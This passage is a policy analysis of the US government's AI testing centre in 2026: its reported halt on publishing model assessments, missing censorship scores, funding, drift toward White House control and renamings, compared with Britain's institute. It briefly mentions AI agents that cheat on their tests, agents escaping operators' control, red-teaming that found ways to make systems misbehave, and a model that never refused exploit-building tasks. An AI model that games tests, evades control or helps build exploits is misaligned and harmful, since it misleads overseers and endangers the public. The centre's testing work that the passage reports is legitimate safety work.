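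Yet the centre published a model assessment little more than five weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Chinese company, is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) released it on 17 July. The centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, followed on 23 July with a joint assessment, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Both releases were substantial. In its 21-page report on GLM-5.2, the centre judged the model probably the most capable "open-weight" system (one whose files anyone can download) at its launch. It also reported that the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. For comparison, it included scores for American models it had tested with some of their safeguards switched off. One was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the family of models whose hacking abilities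 had done much to alarm the administration. So whoever approved the report was not enforcing a complete ban on publishing cyber results.

On 8 November the Associated Press wrote, in the story on ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is too broad. On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft about evaluation methods, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the help that a system gives a person beyond what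 they could already do.)

The same Associated Press story also claimed, more narrowly, that the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular systems perform. This fits the record from August onwards. A 15 November copy of NIST's AI news list shows no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3. However, the list lacks the GLM-5.2 report, so a later assessment could be missing too.

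There are several possible explanations for the two July releases. The halt may have been lifted temporarily, or officials may have exempted Chinese models or begun to approve reports one at a time. The instruction may also have been looser than the Journal's sources said. An exemption for Chinese models would account for both releases, but the centre's assessments of December 2025 and May 2026 were also of Chinese models, so such a halt would have stopped little of what the centre had recently been publishing.

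Case-by-case approval seems the most likely explanation, because it allows for two releases followed by months without any. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of its release. That could reflect a review outside the centre, which would fit case-by-case approval, or just ordinary late editing. No official has publicly explained the sequence.

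If the Journal's account is right, White House officials ordered the halt and the centre complied. The officials had also told the centre in May to take down an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes that removal to the Commerce Department. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have carried out a White House instruction. There is no evidence in either episode that the centre's leaders proposed the silence to protect the centre.

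The centre's own choices are harder to identify. Its staff may have put more effort into guidance because it doesn't rank any company's product, but two other agencies backed the incident practices, which may equally have been assigned to the centre.

Some of the centre's work also reached the public through a partner, Scale AI. In October the company released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, along with results for roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partnership began in February 2025, so it can't have been set up to get around the halt. Findings can come out this way while a government body is silent, but readers then have to rely on a company that sells services to the AI industry.

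Silence looks like a weak way to protect the centre. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and giving up publication would not satisfy someone who wanted control of the testing itself. The Journal's sources also said that the halt had put the centre's future in jeopardy. A testing body also has a harder time showing that it deserves its budget if nobody outside government can see its work.

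An earlier case at NIST began in October 2024, when researchers at a security conference spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise that NIST organised. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of Joe Biden's presidency but did not publish it after Donald Trump took office, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). The article attributes this to possible conflicts with the new administration's policies but doesn't identify who made the decision. If NIST's own managers held the report back in anticipation of trouble, the episode is more like the CDC's retreat from gun research than the 2026 order. They may also have misjudged what their superiors would object to, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar exercise.

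### The missing censorship scores

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to the commerce secretary in a letter of 13 August that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that, under the AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to research the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

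In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It asked the model politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers matched. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, did not include this measure (CAISI, 2026).

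| Chinese models assessed | Released | Main coverage | Censorship scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capabilities, security | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capabilities, adoption | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capabilities, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Capabilities, agent security, safeguards | No |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capabilities and safeguards | No |

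Khanna was right that the scores had disappeared, but they were already missing in May, more than a month before the reported order, so the order can't be the original cause. The DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 assessments were also narrow and may have omitted censorship for lack of time or access. The GLM-5.2 report is stronger evidence of a change because it covered so much else.

It is still unclear whether the centre has stopped running censorship tests or is running them and keeping the results inside the government. In late November, NIST's published task list still included assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. The phrase "as appropriate" allows either the centre or its superiors to withhold results, and no published account shows which of them did.

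### When staff leave

Staff can withdraw from contested work even if their agency does not. Marissa Golden's *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000) examined how common this was among career officials under Ronald Reagan. She chose four agencies whose new political leaders wanted to reverse much of the staff's work: the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the Food and Nutrition Service, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. She interviewed career staff and sorted their reactions into Hirschman's categories of exit, voice and loyalty, plus "neglect", which means staying but making less effort.

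Most of the officials Golden studied cooperated. Many argued with their new superiors first, but they generally believed elected leaders had a right to set policy, and they carried out decisions they disliked. Resistance was strongest in the Civil Rights Division, where lawyers shared a professional identity and a strong commitment to the division's past work. They argued harder, and some left. Golden relies on officials' own accounts, and they may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they neglected their work. Still, her findings count against the idea that a hostile administration will usually face either open revolt or mass resignation.

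Later studies used personnel records, which show departures directly. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) tracks the careers of millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. Senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's.

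Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to compare each employee's party with the president's. Political appointees turned over when the presidency changed party, but career civil servants showed no such cycle. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Senior executives are a small part of the workforce, and they work closely enough with political appointees for a change of president to alter their jobs. Most other employees stay, including many who oppose the president.

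Officials who stay can also perform worse. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the performance of the same procurement officers, who manage government contracts, under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Under a president of the other party, cost overruns on their contracts were 8 percent higher than the average overrun, so if the average contract ran 10 percent over budget, theirs would run 10.8 percent over. Because the study compares officers with themselves, lasting differences between Democrats and Republicans can't explain the result. The pattern fitted a loss of motivation, which is close to what Golden called neglect.

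An AI testing body could suffer the same loss of effort, but it would be harder to detect. Researchers can check a contract's price against the final bill. But a tester who has lost interest might try fewer ways of getting past a model's safeguards and accurately report that none of them worked.

The finding that most civil servants stay applies less well to these bodies. Typical federal employees have pensions, job protection and skills that fit government work, while the US centre's testers are much more likely to be free exiters in Levine's sense. The Associated Press reported departures from the centre but gave no reasons for them. People may have left because of the halt in publication, the turnover of directors or better pay elsewhere, and each cause would call for a different remedy.

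## Negotiation over money, remit and control

An agency that wants to keep its contested work may have to make concessions to its superiors. Its leaders can offer to cut costs, take on new tasks or give up some independence. In return, the agency may get money or access to models or decision-makers, or it may avoid closure.

From outside, a bargain can look like compliance because the agency makes concessions in both cases. If ministers promised nothing in return and would have got everything they wanted anyway, the agency has simply complied. One useful sign of negotiation is that the more powerful party settles for less than it first demanded. It also matters who negotiated, since a department can give away control of a testing unit for its own reasons and get nothing for the unit in return.

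### How Britain's fertility regulator survived

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, created by a 1990 act of Parliament, licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. In July 2010 the Department of Health proposed to abolish it as part of a review of the department's public bodies. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, would take over most of its work, and a new research regulator would license embryo studies. The government wanted fewer regulators and lower costs. It did not propose to change what clinics and researchers could legally do.

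The authority's powers came from statute, so ministers couldn't close it simply by announcing it. The Public Bodies Act, which became law in December 2011, let them transfer those powers by order, but only after a consultation and with Parliament's approval. The consultation ran from June to September 2012 and also covered the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of human organs and tissue. It set out two versions of the transfer and a third option of keeping both authorities but making them find further savings.

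Most respondents opposed a transfer. In January 2013 Anna Soubry, a junior health minister, announced that the government would keep both authorities, and Justin McCracken, a former head of the Health Protection Agency, began an independent review of how they worked. In his review, published later that year, he advised against merging them.

The fertility authority's concessions were mainly about cost. While under threat, it cut the fee clinics paid for each cycle of IVF from £104.50 to £75. It moved into the CQC's London building and began sharing a finance director with the Human Tissue Authority. It kept its legal identity, its power to license treatment and research, and the national register of fertility treatments.

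These economies probably helped, since the third option required that kind of saving. But clinics' fees paid for most of the authority's budget, so closing it would have saved the Treasury little. The CQC's own problems may have mattered more. In March 2012 a report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee harshly criticised the CQC and recommended that it should not take on the authority's work. Peers including Ruth Deech, a former chair of the authority, had also argued against the plan in the House of Lords.

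Ministers had demanded abolition but settled for savings, so the authority did more than comply. However, people outside the authority did much of the persuading, and the law gave them two and a half years to do it. If ministers could have transferred the work in summer 2010, they would have done so before the committee reported on the CQC and before anyone had answered a consultation. The US centre has no such protection, and its superiors have been able to change its position within weeks.

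### A loan that came with conditions

The clearest bargain over the centre's money dates from July 2024, under President Biden. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, agreed to provide $10 million for what was then the AI Safety Institute, matching the institute's whole appropriation for the year. The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, announced the money in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). In exchange, the institute would build evaluation tools and guidance that other federal agencies could use before deploying AI systems.

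Congress had just turned down a request from Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte for an extra $10 million in the ordinary budget, Stevens told FedScoop in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. She welcomed the money from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) but called it a "one-time grant" and said that AI safety needed steady appropriations.

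The money was closer to a loan than a grant. In *Technology Modernization Fund*, a 2026 report, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, says agencies must normally start repaying within a year of the first transfer and finish within five years. From February 2024, the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment unless the General Services Administration and the White House budget office agreed to an exception. If that minimum applied here, NIST owes $5 million. Spread over five years, that would be $1 million a year, a tenth of the centre's appropriation, although NIST could find the money elsewhere in its budget.

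By spring 2026 the Technology Modernization Fund had transferred the full $10 million and NIST had committed about $6.2 million of it, according to the fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. The page lists repayment at 20 percent. Transformer spreads the loan evenly over two years, which gives the centre about $15 million for 2026 instead of $10 million.

The loan therefore raised the centre's spending by half temporarily but did not increase its permanent budget. A director can safely spend such money on computing or a fixed contract, but hiring permanent staff with it creates a salary bill that outlasts the loan. A second loan may not be available, because the law authorising the fund was due to lapse at the end of September 2026, and without renewal the fund could make no new investments.

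The bargain gave the centre clients inside the government. In March 2026 it agreed to supply GSA with tools and guidance for testing the models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI systems, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. At the same time, GSA was drafting contract terms that would let the government test suppliers' models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. It was unclear whether the centre's tools would be used for that purpose. If they were, the work would also involve the centre in a political argument about "woke" AI.

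### New tasks from the White House

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* directed the centre to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of the most advanced models, and with industry to prepare cyberattack response teams for incidents involving AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, also lists assessments of foreign systems among the centre's tasks, including how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. It suggests that the centre's findings might eventually lead to new regulations.

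No published account describes the centre bargaining for these tasks, and a White House plan doesn't provide money. But the plan was valuable to a body whose survival had been in doubt five months earlier, because its managers could now cite the president's own policy to justify requests. NIST did this in early 2026, when it asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for the centre to test. NIST wrote in its notice that the centre needed this service "in order to deliver on this tasking", according to Hansen in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

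The plan also affected what the centre could offer developers. In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the plan and directives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements let the centre test models before release and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

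The centre had to negotiate with companies for access, since any of them could have refused. But it did so within terms that Lutnick had set, and it had much less room to bargain with him.

### Sharing control of the centre

Lutnick had by then reportedly offered to share control of the centre with two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a 12 October report by The Information, says he invited them to "co-manage" it about six months earlier, which would be around April. The source was a senior Commerce Department official, who had a reason to present the loss of control as the department's own idea.

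A June letter from Senator Ted Budd gives the story some indirect support. Budd wanted the centre to resume publishing, and he addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter doesn't mention co-management, but Budd evidently thought the two White House officials could decide the matter.

If Lutnick did make the offer, he was offering to give up the centre's independence as well as his own authority. It is unknown what he got in return. He may have hoped for better relations with the White House, or he may have expected to lose control anyway. In either case, the centre's leaders may have had no say.

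On 2 June, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which divided the work of testing advanced models. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary scheme for developers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter.

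The order moved an important part of the government's testing to agencies with larger budgets and secret premises. Cyber capability was also one of the centre's specialities. The division is reasonable, since a serious test of a model's hacking skills may involve secret vulnerabilities that a standards agency shouldn't handle. Budd accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but wanted the two bodies to work together, with the centre publishing what it could.

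The drafting of the order shows that the companies and the centre's parent department had bargaining power. A May draft, which Trump had rejected, would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts. The only other notable change the firm found in that part of the order requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, who heads the parent department, as well as the officials already listed, but it doesn't give the centre itself a vote.

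### Whether the move took place

The October report said that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department.

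Four weeks later, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It still described the centre as part of the Commerce Department, with the head of NIST as acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The evidence supports an informal reporting line but not a completed move. The three officials may have moved without an announcement, or the administration may have dropped the plan and asked for regular reports instead. Cairncross, one of the two men who were to supervise them, had also left his post as national cyber director by late November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was standing in for him.

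An informal reporting line to the White House could be worse for the centre than a formal transfer, because White House officials can then give instructions while NIST still has to find the money and answer for the results. A transfer would make the White House responsible for the centre's budget and staff, and Congress would know whom to question.

### What closeness to power has bought

Supporters argue that the White House makes the important decisions about advanced AI, so findings that don't reach it have little effect. Officials who rely on a testing body also have a reason to fund it. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer contact with Trump's circle could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. On this reasoning, these benefits justify losing some independence.

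Events in mid-2026 support the claim about influence. The Commerce Department formally blocked Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, received a briefing on the technology and held technical meetings with Anthropic. His staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their findings apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer judged that the centre had been "sidelined" but was not under threat.

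Good technical work was clearly not enough to gain a hearing. But if the October report is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had by then had about two months to act on Lutnick's invitation, and their involvement had not given the centre much weight either. A supporter could reply that an invitation is a weak form of closeness and that the episode is an argument for moving the officials. The informal reporting began too recently to test that reply.

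The UK institute is better evidence for the supporters. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work. In the safety documents published with their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none.

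But the UK institute also had almost six times the US centre's money and more than three times its staff, so its influence may come from having more to offer. Leung can also take the institute's findings to the prime minister as an adviser, whereas former officials say the US centre's staff answer to an office that can tell them what to do.

The evidence on money is weaker. The appropriation has stayed flat, and the loan came from the previous administration, so neither can be a reward for cooperating with this one. The supporters' best evidence is the administration's request to raise the centre's funding to $28 million for fiscal 2027. But departments usually prepare budget requests many months ahead, so much of this one was probably prepared before Lutnick's invitation. White House support can change the president's request, but Congress sets the centre's funding.

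Critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is some evidence of muting. Cairncross, one of the two officials Lutnick reportedly invited in April, was reportedly among those who told the centre in June to stop publishing its model assessments. The critics gave no example of an altered finding, which would be much more serious because readers could not detect it as they could a missing report.

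The motive also looks different from the one the critics fear. Budd, a Republican who wanted to help American developers, asked for more publication, and according to reports of the halt, security officials wanted more say over testing. A criticism from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, fits these events better. He argued that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

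The reported halt also shows how little independence the centre had left to bargain with. Being a Commerce Department unit at the time did not protect its right to publish. This strengthens the supporters' case, since the centre has less to lose by moving closer to the White House. But it also means the centre can offer the White House little that the White House could not take anyway. So far, the centre's published gains from the arrangement do not include a larger budget, a guaranteed role or a promise about which reports it may release. On the available evidence, sharing control looks more like compliance than a bargain.

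Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, a goal that may conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. A move there might end the conflict between growth and safety, but the centre would still answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

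### Money from companies or foundations

A testing body short of public money might look for private money. American agencies generally can't add to their appropriations without Congress's permission, but the Commerce Department is legally allowed to accept gifts. Donors could expect something in return, which is a harder problem than legal permission.

AI companies have the most money and the most direct interest in the results. They already support the centre in kind by lending it models and engineers' time, and a company that dislikes an evaluation can become less helpful next time. Cash donations would make the centre more dependent on them. The fertility authority drew most of its income from the clinics it inspected, but they had to pay its fees to keep their licences, so a clinic that was angry about an inspection couldn't cut the authority's budget. A voluntary donor to the US centre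 could stop giving.

Companies are instead funding their own checks. Six of them signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, promising to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

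Such auditors could relieve a small centre of routine work, but they could also give the administration a reason not to fund it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. According to the story, companies can limit these evaluators' access or drop them. The centre's agreements are also voluntary, but its staff's salaries don't depend on the company whose model they are testing.

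In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue for an international body, independent of AI developers, that would watch for AI systems operating outside human control. They consider lasting money from outside the industry the most valuable single reform, and think that foundations, which have no AI models to sell, could pay for the work to begin. Their literature review and 14 expert interviews show that some specialists want such funding, but not that a body funded this way would last.

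Philanthropy suits a new organisation better than it suits the US centre. Foundations change their priorities and their grants usually run for a few years, so the centre would be exchanging an uncertain appropriation for funding that is also uncertain. A gift could also become a political liability. The White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns over his past employment at Anthropic, and it might be just as suspicious of a donor with strong views on AI risk. Members of Congress who would rather not pay for the centre could also cite the gift as a reason not to.

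## Reframing the mission under a new name

An agency with little bargaining power can still change how it describes itself, or its superiors can change the description for it. Sometimes only the name changes. Sometimes the tasks stay the same but the justification changes, for instance when officials who once defended model testing as a way to protect the public start defending it as a way to help exporters. In other cases the remit changes, so staff drop some tasks and take on others, as happened when Congress renamed the health-research agency in 1999.

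A body can announce all of this in a single press release. Readers can separate the changes by comparing the body's tasks before and after, then checking whether its published work changed too. The second check is necessary because a task can stay on a website long after staff have stopped doing it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Two early texts set out the US centre's original mission. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, promising standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". The institute's strategy of May 2024 was more general, aiming to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other organisations working on the subject. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety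 Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, spoke in March 2024 of reducing the risks of models and using watermarks to separate real content from synthetic.

Howard Lutnick replaced this mission in June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the renamed centre. The table compares them with the founding texts and with the task list on NIST's website in late November 2026.

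| Task | Founding texts, 2023–24 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Emerging risks of advanced models | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same |
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | Kept for security | Same |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Kept | Same |
| Work with other federal agencies | Yes | Kept, with the main security departments named | Same |
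| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped | Absent |
| Addressing "known impacts" | Yes | Dropped | Absent |
| Assessing foreign systems | Not listed | Added: capabilities, adoption, hidden "backdoors", foreign influence | Same |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments | Replaced by opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of standards | Same |

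The June 2025 statement changed the centre's name, its justification and part of its remit. None of the six tasks in the statement uses the word "safety". The centre kept its main job of testing models for a few severe dangers, with the developers' consent, but lost its work on synthetic content and its open-ended concern with AI's existing effects on people. The biggest reversal was in its international role. The centre had been set up partly to agree common approaches with allies, and now it had to resist their regulations.

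Lutnick's justification does not match this list well. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". But the institute never had the power to limit anyone, and national security is the stated reason for much of the testing he kept. His complaint makes more sense as a message to the president's supporters, who disliked Joe Biden's AI policy in general, than as a description of the institute's work.

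The institute's name seems to have been less settled than its tasks. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration was about to adopt a name that kept the word "safety". One of its two unnamed sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. If the sources were right, someone removed "safety" at a late stage. It is unknown whether the same person rewrote the international task, or whether anyone at the institute had a say in either change.

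### "Super intelligence"

The second renaming began on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 a few hours after a White House lunch with technology executives. The order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text and describes the order's aim as improving the technology's public image. It also cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

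Under the order, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, and older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that the order changes very little for now and contains no penalties. But on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers people who still use the old term "THE ENEMY".

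NIST complied quickly. It last modified its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the signing, presumably to give the page that title. The centre became CAISSI that autumn.

Apart from the new name and the switch from "AI" to "SI", the six tasks on the NIST page match those of June 2025 almost word for word. The earlier text twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, while the later one refers to "NIST staff". That could reflect an internal reorganisation or just tidier drafting. The page still refers to the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, so it doesn't look as if anyone rethought the list when the name changed.

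This renaming changed only the centre's name, and we can infer very little about the centre from it, because every agency that deals with AI received the same instruction. The order may still affect the centre's remit later. It gave Michael Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* predicts that the proposal will affect the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most powerful systems, NIST could lose its authority over ordinary ones. The order doesn't require Kratsios to publish his proposal, and only Congress can enact it.

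### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told an AI summit in Paris that the technology must stay free of ideological bias, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The government said that a focus on security would protect the public and so help AI to spread through the economy, though the new name could be read as a gesture to Washington.

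The institute's founding document of November 2023 listed four subjects for it to evaluate: capabilities that could be used for harm as well as good; effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and harm to privacy; the safety and security of AI systems; and loss of human control.

The 2025 announcement concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It created a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". "Freedom of speech" is vague here and could cover research on disinformation, since deciding which claims are false comes close to deciding what people may say.

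In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had concentrated on security from the start and was now moving to the next stage. Hogarth's account is fair for most of the staff, who were already testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. Kyle's is harder to defend, because the institute lost a task when its minister ruled out work on bias, since its founding document includes biased outputs.

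The institute had also already begun its work on bias. When it described its approach to evaluations in early 2024, one of its examples was a test of whether a language model gave a teenager different career advice depending on how rich the parents were. So the British change did narrow the remit, though bias had never been the largest part of it.

It is less clear who wanted the change. Kyle announced the decision, and Hogarth, the institute's chair, endorsed it in public, as a chair probably would in any case. Hogarth may have asked for the change or helped shape it so that the testing stayed intact, but the two men's statements don't show whether he did.

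### "Ideological bias" and the consortium

NIST made a change similar to the British decision on bias, but it applied to outside researchers. In 2024 NIST had set up a consortium alongside the institute, with about 200 companies, universities and other organisations that would help it develop measurements and guidelines. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent the members a revised research agreement. In the old version, NIST encouraged them to find and correct models that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it removed that passage and references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin from the agreement.

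Whoever drafted the agreement took its new language from the president. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias" and listed human flourishing and economic competitiveness among its aims. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), had already promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". The wording may have come from a NIST manager trying to keep the consortium out of trouble or from an order by a Commerce Department appointee, but Knight's report doesn't establish which.

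"Ideological bias" is also a poor instruction for a measurement agency because it doesn't define an unbiased answer. To measure discrimination, a tester can change the name on a job application and see whether the model's judgement changes. Measuring political slant requires an agreed neutral position, but the argument is usually about what counts as neutral.

NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported. NIST attributed the change to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan and said the group would now concentrate on innovation and adoption. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

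In 2024, the consortium's five original working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. The reorganised consortium has six task groups, none of them dedicated to synthetic content. Separate groups cover chemical and biological security, evaluation methods, documentation, and the drafting of testing standards. Another supports ARIA, a NIST programme begun in 2024 to study how AI systems affect people in realistic use, so some of the older interest in social effects has survived outside the centre.

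The sixth group mostly does not continue the earlier work on bias, despite its title, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the group will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. The aim is to make language models safe for intelligence analysts to use. That is worthwhile, but it will do little for people harmed by biased models elsewhere, such as those turned down for loans.

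None of the six groups has "ideological bias" in its title either. The March 2025 priority may have been mainly a matter of wording, or members may have worked on it out of public view. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders cannot compare the members' work before and after the change.

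### Continuity or narrowing

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the June 2025 renaming of the US institute as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement the group published (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By contrast, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness (Carvao, 2025).

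Carson had a tactical reason to stress continuity, since his group wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, and legislators are unlikely to fund a body that its own supporters say is finished. He could still be right. Both men were also judging an announcement, before the centre had published much, if anything, under its new name.

The centre's later work supports Carson on testing. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cyber capabilities and software development. Cyber capabilities and safeguards remained the main subjects of the assessments published in 2025 and 2026. NIST's list of AI news, up to June 2026, also includes guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. This guidance and the centre's blog post about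 AI agents that cheat on their tests would both have fitted the institute's work under its old name.

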